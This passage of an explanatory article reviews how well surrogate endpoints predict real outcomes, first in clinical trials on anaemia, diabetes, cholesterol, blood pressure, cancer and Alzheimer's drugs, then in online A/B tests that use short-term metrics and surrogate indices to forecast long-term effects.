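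None of the three trials found that the higher target prevented these events. In TREAT, it nearly doubled the number of patients who had strokes, from 53 to 101. It also reduced the number who needed transfusions, from 496 to 297, and modestly reduced fatigue. Per 1,000 patients, about 24 more had strokes and 97 fewer needed transfusions. Whether that is a net gain depends on how a patient weighs one against the other, but Pfeffer and colleagues expected the risk of stroke to outweigh the benefits for many people.

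Szczech, Barnhart and colleagues (2008) reanalysed CHOIR in *Secondary analysis of the choir trial epoetin-α dose and achieved hemoglobin outcomes*. They found that high doses of epoetin-α were associated with more events, and that among patients who reached their assigned target, the higher target carried no detectable extra risk. The harm may therefore come from the dose, or from trying to raise haemoglobin in patients who respond poorly to the drug, rather than from higher haemoglobin itself. But patients who reach a high target easily are probably healthier to begin with, and comparing only them loses the protection against bias that random assignment gives. A trial would have to assign doses at random to settle the question.

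Other treatments also suggest that the same haemoglobin level can come with different risks. In *Executive Summary of the KDIGO 2026 Clinical Practice Guideline*, an international guideline for kidney doctors, Babitt, Berns and colleagues (2026) discuss newer pills that raise haemoglobin about as much as the older injections. Overall results for serious harm are similar, but some studies suggest that at least some of the pills cause more cardiovascular events, particularly in patients not on dialysis. Measuring only haemoglobin would not detect such a difference.

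Babitt and colleagues recommend a haemoglobin target of no more than 11.5 g/dl for adults on the injections. They are unsure whether anaemia causes the deaths and heart disease associated with it, or whether treating it has benefits that the drugs' harms cancel out. According to *Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents in the Management of Anemia*, the FDA, by contrast, dropped its haemoglobin target of 10–12 g/dl in 2011 and advised doctors to use the lowest dose that reduces the need for transfusions, which matters directly to patients.

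### Blood sugar targets in diabetes

HbA1c is a blood test that measures average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Before the ACCORD trial, observational studies had found that each additional percentage point of HbA1c was associated with an 18% higher risk of cardiovascular events and a 12–14% higher risk of death. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 10,251 high-risk patients to an HbA1c target of either below 6.0% or 7.0–7.9%. The groups reached medians of 6.4% and 7.5%, respectively.

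If the observational association were entirely causal, this 1.1-point difference would have lowered deaths by about 12%. Instead, 257 patients died in the stricter group and 203 in the other, a hazard ratio of 1.22 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The trial's leaders ended the stricter treatment after an average of 3.5 years, by which time it had caused about one extra death per 95 patients.

The result also depends on which outcome one counts. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* reports that 3.6% of patients in the stricter group had a nonfatal heart attack, compared with 4.6% in the other group, but 2.6% died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 1.8%. The main outcome, which combined these with nonfatal strokes, occurred in 352 patients in the stricter group and 371 in the other, which was not a significant difference.

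The trial cannot separate the effect of lower blood sugar from the effects of the methods used to lower it, because patients in the stricter group took more drugs of every class and had more frequent changes of dose. Dangerously low blood sugar could have contributed to the difference in deaths, since episodes that required medical help occurred at an annual rate of 3.1% in the stricter group and 1.0% in the other. But the committee that reviewed deaths classified only one in each group as probably related to low blood sugar, and exploratory analyses of severe episodes, particular drugs and weight gain did not explain the difference.

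*Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* (2010) disputes that low HbA1c itself was harmful. Within the trial, the excess deaths were associated with HbA1c that stayed above 7% despite intensive treatment. This explanation resembles the alternative reading of CHOIR and has the same weakness. Patients who do not respond to treatment may be sicker in ways nobody measured. Both analyses still suggest that treating to a target is riskiest in patients who have trouble reaching it.

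Shaughnessy's summary of a nine-year follow-up reports that overall mortality no longer differed between the groups, but cardiovascular deaths were still more common in the group that had received stricter treatment, with a hazard ratio of 1.20. The stage of the disease may also affect the outcome. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* contrasts ACCORD, whose patients had long-standing diabetes and a high cardiovascular risk, with a British trial in newly diagnosed patients, where early intensive treatment led to fewer heart attacks and other large-vessel problems in later years.

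### LDL cholesterol and blood pressure

LDL has proved a much better target. In the IMPROVE-IT trial, published in 2015, 18,144 patients with recent acute heart disease took a statin, and half also took ezetimibe, which reduces how much cholesterol the gut absorbs. Average LDL was 54 mg/dl with ezetimibe and 70 mg/dl without it. Over seven years, 32.7% of the ezetimibe group and 34.7% of the statin-only group had a cardiovascular event or died of cardiovascular causes.

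The FOURIER trial gave 27,564 patients on statins either a placebo or evolocumab, an antibody that helps the liver remove LDL from the blood. Evolocumab lowered median LDL from 92 to 30 mg/dl. Over about two years, 9.8% of patients on evolocumab had cardiovascular events, compared with 11.3% on placebo. No loss of benefit appeared even at LDL levels far below those doctors had previously aimed for.

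Treatment did not reduce deaths from all causes in either trial, and critics dispute how much very low LDL extends life. Supporters reply that FOURIER was short and that heart attacks and strokes matter in themselves. So the evidence for LDL as a surrogate is stronger for cardiovascular events than for survival, at least over a few years.

The SPRINT trial (2015) compared systolic blood pressure targets of below 120 and below 140 mm Hg in 9,361 high-risk patients without diabetes. After a year, the groups averaged 121 and 136. The stricter group had fewer main cardiovascular events (243 compared with 319) and fewer deaths (155 compared with 210), but more fainting, dangerously low blood pressure and sudden kidney injury.

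Much of the dispute over SPRINT concerns how to apply its results. Many patients in the trial sat alone while a machine took their blood pressure, which usually produces lower readings than an ordinary clinic visit, so a doctor who aims for 120 with ordinary measurements may treat patients more intensively than the trial did. ACCORD had compared the same two targets in 4,733 of its patients, all of whom had diabetes, and found no significant reduction in its main outcome, though strokes fell. A larger Chinese trial in diabetes, BPROAD (2024), found 21% fewer cardiovascular events with the stricter target but no significant reduction in deaths. ACCORD was probably too small to detect the benefit for cardiovascular events.

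### Why stronger treatment helps in some cases and harms in others

Whether treating a surrogate improves the outcome depends partly on whether the surrogate helps cause that outcome. LDL particles enter artery walls and help form the deposits that cause heart attacks. People born with gene variants that lower LDL have fewer heart attacks, and several kinds of drug that lower LDL in different ways also prevent heart attacks. But gene variants that raise only HDL do not seem to protect people. High HDL may mostly be a sign of good health, just as extra heartbeats after a heart attack may mostly be a sign of damage.

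Even when a surrogate is on the causal pathway to a disease, a drug that improves it can do harm through other effects that the surrogate doesn't measure. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter, which should have prevented some heart attacks, but deaths rose.

Side effects can also grow faster than benefits as doctors pursue a stricter target. In an invented example, each step of improvement in a marker prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients. Each step also needs twice as much additional drug as the step before, starting from one unit, and each unit of the drug causes 2 deaths:

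| Steps of improvement | Deaths prevented through the marker | Deaths caused by the drug | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 30 | 14 | 16 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 62 | −12 |

The marker is fully causal and keeps improving, but the number of lives saved peaks at three steps. In a trial that compared three steps with four, there would be six more deaths under the stricter target, even though both targets are better than no treatment. ACCORD and CHOIR also compared two levels of treatment, so they are not evidence that lowering blood sugar or treating anaemia is worse than doing nothing. TREAT had a placebo group, but 46% of that group received at least one dose of the drug, so it does not settle the question for anaemia either.

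### Drugs approved on surrogates

The largest advantage of surrogate endpoints is that they give results sooner. *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* (Simon, Al-Sawaf and colleagues, 2024) describes a leukaemia trial in which a newer drug combination clearly delayed progression, but survival still did not differ significantly after six years of follow-up. If every approval had to wait for survival data, many patients would relapse or die before they could take a drug that works. A long remission on a well-tolerated treatment can also be worth having even if the patient lives no longer.

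Trials that use surrogates can also be smaller and cheaper, so researchers can test more treatments. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. HIV treatment is probably the best example of the practice working well. Regulators approved drugs in the 1990s based on immune cell counts and later on the amount of virus in the blood, and drug combinations that suppressed the virus turned a usually fatal infection into a manageable one.

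But small, short trials provide little information about harm. In a trial with 50 patients per group, CAST's excess of 4.8 percentage points would amount to two or three extra deaths, which would be easy to miss. Manyara and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record the true outcome even when a trial is too small to support a conclusion about it.

The FDA's accelerated approval programme lets companies sell drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, and normally requires a further trial to confirm that benefit. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed up 46 cancer approvals granted between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 (43%). The FDA had nevertheless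 converted 29 to regular approval, in many cases because the drug had improved another surrogate, such as progression-free survival.

For the other 57% of approvals, patients and doctors still did not know after five years whether the drug helped people live longer or better. Some confirmatory trials were unfinished, and others did not measure survival well enough to find an effect, so some of these drugs may still be useful.

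The hardest dispute concerns Alzheimer's disease, in which deposits of a protein called amyloid build up in the brain. In 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to aducanumab because it removed amyloid. Only one of the drug's two main trials had found slower decline at the high dose, and the agency's outside advisers had overwhelmingly judged the clinical evidence inadequate. In 2024 the manufacturer, Biogen, announced that it would stop selling the drug.

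A related antibody, lecanemab, did better. In a trial of 1,795 patients, scores on an 18-point scale of impairment worsened by 1.21 points over 18 months with lecanemab and 1.66 with a placebo. The FDA gave it full approval in 2023. Supporters argue that the difference between the groups will grow over the years. Critics doubt that patients or their families would notice a difference of 0.45 points, and point out that scans showed brain swelling in 12.6% of patients on lecanemab and 1.7% of those on the placebo.

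The result supports some causal role for amyloid, but it also suggests that removing it has limited benefit. By the end of the trial, the average treated patient's amyloid was below the usual threshold for an abnormal scan, so further removal could add little. Yet treated patients continued to decline at about three quarters of the placebo group's rate. The method of lowering amyloid also matters. Verubecestat, which blocks amyloid production, reduced amyloid in spinal fluid by more than 60% without slowing decline.

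US rules have since become stricter about confirmation. A December 2022 law lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and gives it a faster way to withdraw a drug. Under draft guidance from January 2025, "under way" generally means that enrolment has begun and the company has a realistic completion date. In further draft guidance in August 2025, the FDA advised companies to examine overall survival in randomized cancer trials for signs of harm, even when survival is not the main outcome.

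These rules do not make the FDA less willing to accept new surrogates. In April 2024 its cancer advisers voted unanimously to support accelerated approval in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, based on tests for the few cancer cells that remain after treatment. Simon and colleagues see the vote as a sign of trust in such tests, but think there is still incomplete evidence that the tests predict survival in other slow-growing blood cancers.

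### What the trials can reveal about the fraction recovered

A trial with two groups can show whether following the surrogate led to the better choice. Measured against a random pick between the two, the fraction recovered is 100% if it did and −100% if it led to the worse one. Judged by observed deaths, the fraction was −100% in CAST, the torcetrapib trial and ACCORD, and 100% in SPRINT. In ACCORD, it was 100% when judged by nonfatal heart attacks instead.

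One could combine many trials by dividing the total gain from following the surrogate by the total gain from always choosing the better group. But the trials described here would give a misleading ratio, because several became famous for their surprising results. A fair estimate would need every trial of comparable treatments, including the many in which the surrogate and the outcome improved together.

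The best achievable gain is even harder to find. In the invented example above, stopping at four steps saves 10 of a possible 16 lives, or 63%, and continuing to five loses 12, or −75%. Nobody could calculate those percentages from a trial that compared only two of the levels. Babitt and colleagues describe this problem in a trial of iron for dialysis patients, where the higher of two doses led to fewer deaths and cardiovascular events. The best dose might lie between the two, or above both.

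There may also be a better treatment that nobody has tested yet. In a 2015 trial of 7,020 patients with diabetes and cardiovascular disease, empagliflozin lowered HbA1c by at most about half a percentage point, but reduced deaths from 8.3% to 5.7%. A doctor who chose diabetes drugs by their effect on HbA1c would have had little reason to prefer it. When ACCORD's leaders stopped its stricter blood sugar treatment in 2008, nobody knew that a diabetes drug could reduce deaths that much.

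## Choosing short-term metrics for online experiments

Unlike most areas of medicine, large online companies have many comparable trials that nobody selected for their results. They run randomized experiments called A/B tests, which show a change to the product to a random subset of users. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 tests a year. A typical test lasts between three days and three months.

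Companies that run online experiments mainly want to improve long-term outcomes, such as whether subscribers stay. Most changes have a tiny effect on these outcomes, so even a test with millions of users may give an estimate that is mostly noise. Teams therefore often use short-term metrics, such as clicks, to decide what to launch. One can grade such a metric by the total long-term gain from the launches chosen with it.

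### Correlation and noise

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, assume that each test's true effects on the metric and on the long-term outcome come from a common distribution. The test measures the effect on the metric with some noise. They define proxy quality as the correlation between the measured effect on the metric and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

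proxy quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / signal variance)

Here r is the correlation between the two true effects, and the signal variance is the variance of the true effects on the metric across tests. The noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of users in the test.

Suppose a company launches every change with a positive measured effect on the metric. If effects are jointly normal and average zero, a formula from Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, implies an average long-term gain per test of

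0.399 × σ × proxy quality

where σ is the standard deviation of the true long-term effects. Perfect knowledge of those effects would gain 0.399σ. Proxy quality is therefore the fraction recovered, as in the earlier correlation identity.

As an invented example, let σ be 1 and consider 100 tests. Metric A has a correlation of 0.9 with the long-term outcome, but in the smallest tests its noise variance is 8 times its signal variance. Metric B has a correlation of only 0.5, with a ratio of 0.5625. For the long-term outcome itself, the ratio is 24. The total gains are:

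| Users per test | Deciding by the measured long-term outcome | Deciding by metric A | Deciding by metric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest size | 8.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| 4 times as many | 15.1 | 20.7 | 18.7 |
| 10 times as many | 21.6 | 26.8 | 19.4 |
| Unlimited | 39.9 | 35.9 | 19.9 |

In the smallest tests, B has the lower correlation but produces a third more gain than A, because it is much less noisy. A produces more gain once tests are about 2.8 times as large. In the smallest tests, B also produces twice as much gain as the measured long-term outcome does, so its fraction recovered would be 200% if measured against that outcome instead of perfect knowledge.

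With the same number of users, many small tests can gain more than fewer large ones. The users needed for 100 of the smallest tests would fill only 25 tests four times as large. Those 25 tests, decided by A, would gain about 5.2, compared with 16.0 for the 100 small tests decided by B. This assumes that the company has 100 equally promising ideas and that extra tests cost nothing.

### The best mix depends on the size of the test

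Tripuraneni and colleagues combine several metrics, choosing weights that maximize the correlation between the measured effect on the combination and the true long-term effect. This is mathematically the same problem as finding the investment portfolio with the best ratio of return to risk. Two metrics that move together do not both get a large weight. As a test grows, the weights shift from precise metrics towards noisier ones that are better aligned with the long-term outcome.

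The raw correlation between measured effects is a poor estimate of r because chance differences between the groups affect both measurements, as in the cancer screening trials. In one artificial example in the paper, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, and the noise has twice their variance and a correlation of 0.7. The measured effects then have a correlation of 0.53. Tripuraneni and colleagues fit a statistical model that separates true variation from noise.

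They tried the method on 307 tests of a recommendation system, fitting the weights on some tests and evaluating them on others. The agreement score counts tests in which the metric and the long-term outcome both moved significantly in the same direction, subtracts those in which they moved in opposite directions, and rescales the result:

| Metric | Tests with a significant change | Agreement score | Proxy quality |
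|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 6% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Metric 2 | 37% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Metric 3 | 17% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Fixed mix from an earlier method | 18% | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Mix that depends on test size | 18% | 0.67 | 0.30 |

Metric 1 agrees with the long-term outcome far more than Metric 2 does, but Metric 2 has the higher quality because Metric 1 so rarely shows a detectable change. Under the normal model, the best mix recovers 30% of the possible gain and gets the sign of the long-term effect right about 60% of the time. Its advantage over the fixed mix is small, and the paper gives no margin of error for that advantage.

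### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-term outcomes into one metric, a prediction of the long-term outcome. The researchers use historical records to fit a model that predicts a person's long-term outcome from their short-term outcomes and background characteristics. In a new experiment, they calculate this prediction, called the surrogate index, for everyone and compare its average in the treatment and control groups. With a linear model and a randomized experiment, this amounts to multiplying the effect on each short-term outcome by its regression coefficient and adding up the results.

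The main assumption, surrogacy, is Prentice's condition that the treatment gives no further information about the long-term outcome once the short-term outcomes are known. The method also requires comparability, meaning that short-term outcomes predict the long-term one in the same way in the records and in the new experiment. The method can fail on clickbait. If the records come from informative advertisements, clicks predict purchases, but a misleading advertisement can attract clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding time spent on the website to the index would reduce the error.

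Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job training programme in Riverside, California. In the experiment, the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. An index built from the first six quarters, using a model fitted to three other sites, put this effect at 6.1 points. The average effect over those six quarters was higher, at 11.7 points, because the benefit later faded. With only one quarter of data, the index gave an estimate of 1.1 points. Researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results.

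Both assumptions are hard to meet in online products. Some people use a service heavily and also stay subscribed because they have more free time, so historical data overstate how much short-term use affects retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden causes like this can make the index overstate long-term effects, even if the whole effect passes through the short-term outcomes.

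A launched change also stays in place after the test ends. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* that the standard index estimates the lasting effect of a temporary change and misses the effect of keeping the change in place. Their method predicts outcomes in stages, with the treatment continuing at each stage. In two WeChat experiments with over a million users each, it reduced bias by 59.8% on average compared with two simpler forecasts.

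Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found evidence against surrogacy and comparability in 196 DoorDash experiments. Treatment effects followed a different trend over time from the outcomes (p = 0.00002). The researchers instead predicted an experiment's effect on day 55 from its effects on days 6 to 19, using a regression fitted to similar past experiments. This was more accurate than versions of the surrogate index built from group averages, but they lacked the individual data needed to test the standard index. They also compared their predictions with measured effects, which include chance differences between groups. These differences can last from the first weeks to day 55, so some of the accuracy may come from predicting noise.

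### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

A biased surrogate index can still lead to good launch decisions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this on 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. Their index used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its average over 63 days. They classified each version's effect as significantly positive, significantly negative or neither, first using the index and then using all 63 days of data, and compared the results.

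The index and the 63-day results gave the same verdict about 95% of the time. But 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have matched them 79% of the time. The index showed no significant effect in 86.5% of cases, so the two could have agreed at most 92.5% of the time, and the published figures cannot all be exact. The two measures also share data, since the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average.

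Using the index to choose launches would have selected 65% of the changes that the 63-day data supported launching. Those data supported 79% of the launches selected, and none of the selected changes had a significantly negative 63-day effect. The missed changes were probably mostly borderline, in which case the selected ones would have delivered more than 65% of the gain from launching every supported change.

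Zhang and colleagues calculate that a company would need about 53% more two-week tests than two-month tests to achieve the same gains. They conclude that the faster cycle is probably worthwhile, because shorter tests could raise testing capacity by up to 300%. This conclusion depends on the company having enough additional ideas of the same quality.

### Grading a whole decision rule

Companies rarely launch a change just because one metric improved. Their launch rules may also require statistical significance, or block any change that causes more app crashes. Chou and colleagues evaluate the whole rule by the total long-term gain it would have produced in past tests.

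Applying the rule to each past test and adding up the winners' measured long-term effects overstates the gain, because some versions win through luck, and the same luck often raises their measured long-term effect. In the simulation's main settings, with a million users per group, noise contributes as much as the true effects to the covariance between the metric and the long-term outcome, so the estimated gain is twice the real one. Adding users to each test reduces this bias, but adding tests does not.

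Their solution is to split each test's users randomly into equal parts, choose a winner using all parts but one, and measure the winner's long-term outcome in the part left out. This resembles the leave-one-out grading of best-of-n described earlier, with groups of users in place of repeated scores.

This estimate is too low because the rule uses data from fewer users. According to the formulas, in the same simulation settings, it is 23% too low with two parts and 4% too low with ten.

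The method depends on measuring the outcome in the held-out users. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) warns that if a model predicts the outcomes instead, fitting that model on a separate sample generally does not rule out false gains, even with data from randomized trials.

Chou and colleagues applied their method to 123 Netflix tests. In the simple calculation, a rule that accepted a significant result on either the old metric or a new one scored far higher than a rule that used only the new one. With held-out users, the two rules looked about equally good. Netflix adopted the either-or rule, which had an estimated 33% higher return than the existing rule, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. The 33% may be somewhat inflated because the researchers picked this rule after trying others on the same tests.

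*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) makes a similar comparison for rules that decide which customers to target. A rule learned from one to six months of revenue did not detectably outperform the existing policy. A rule learned from a surrogate index performed similarly to one learned from actual 18-month revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison had little statistical power.

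### Blending a metric with the goal

Companies sometimes measure both the proxy and the outcome they want during the test, but the second measurement is very noisy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, derives how much weight to give each. For large enough tests, the best weights are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²)·N)⁻¹·c

Σ is the covariance matrix of the true effects across tests, and N is the covariance matrix of the noise. The vector c contains the covariance of each true effect with the true effect on the goal, and z is the threshold for statistical significance. As the number of users grows, N shrinks to zero and all the weight moves to the goal.

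The significance threshold further penalizes noisy metrics. By Chou's formula, a one-sided 5% threshold would reduce the gains in the smallest tests of the earlier example from 12.0 to 3.6 for A and from 16.0 to 9.8 for B. Both gains fall because the threshold rejects many changes that would probably help. A company may still want a threshold if launches are costly.

Some changes affect a proxy such as clicks but not the goal. A larger test is more likely to find their effect on the proxy significant, so a team that relies only on the proxy is more likely to launch them. In Chou's simulations, the rate of launching changes with no effect on the goal rose with test size unless the proxy and the goal were perfectly correlated.

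The Netflix application used 15 tests, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the goal. The spread of measured effects was about 12 times the typical noise for clicks and twice the noise for plays. At the median size of about 5 million users per group, the best blend gave 52% of the weight to clicks. Below about 2 million, the best blend used only clicks, and at 25 million it gave about 90% of the weight to plays. At every size observed, choosing by clicks alone produced higher expected returns in plays than choosing by plays alone. These returns come from the fitted model, not from following up actual launches.

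### When teams aim at the metric

All these methods learn from past tests and assume that future ones will be similar. Sigerson and colleagues discussed this and other problems at a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. One participant described how a metric can stop predicting long-term results once teams try to raise it. Suppose past tests show that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. A team could then send users a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 engagement without creating the lasting interest that made it predictive. Participants also said that an index learned from older notification tests can become outdated as the kinds of notification change.

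If metric B's correlation with the long-term outcome fell from 0.5 to 0.3 in the earlier example, the gain from the smallest tests would fall from 16.0 to 9.6, but the measured improvements in B could be the same. The workshop provides examples of this problem but no estimate of how common it is or how quickly metrics decay.

Participants largely agreed that effects rarely change sign over time, and that it is often hard to find a better metric than the short-term version of the long-term outcome. The exceptions included pricing, aggressive monetization of games and changes to content quality. When Facebook removed several quality signals, including one against clickbait, from its ranking for some users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above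 that of the comparison group.

Participants agreed that a company needs at least some long experiments to validate a surrogate index. But companies tend to stop ordinary tests early when the effects are very large, especially when they are clearly harmful. The tests that run long enough to check a metric therefore include few large effects, and they provide less evidence on how well the metric predicts harm than on how well it predicts benefit.
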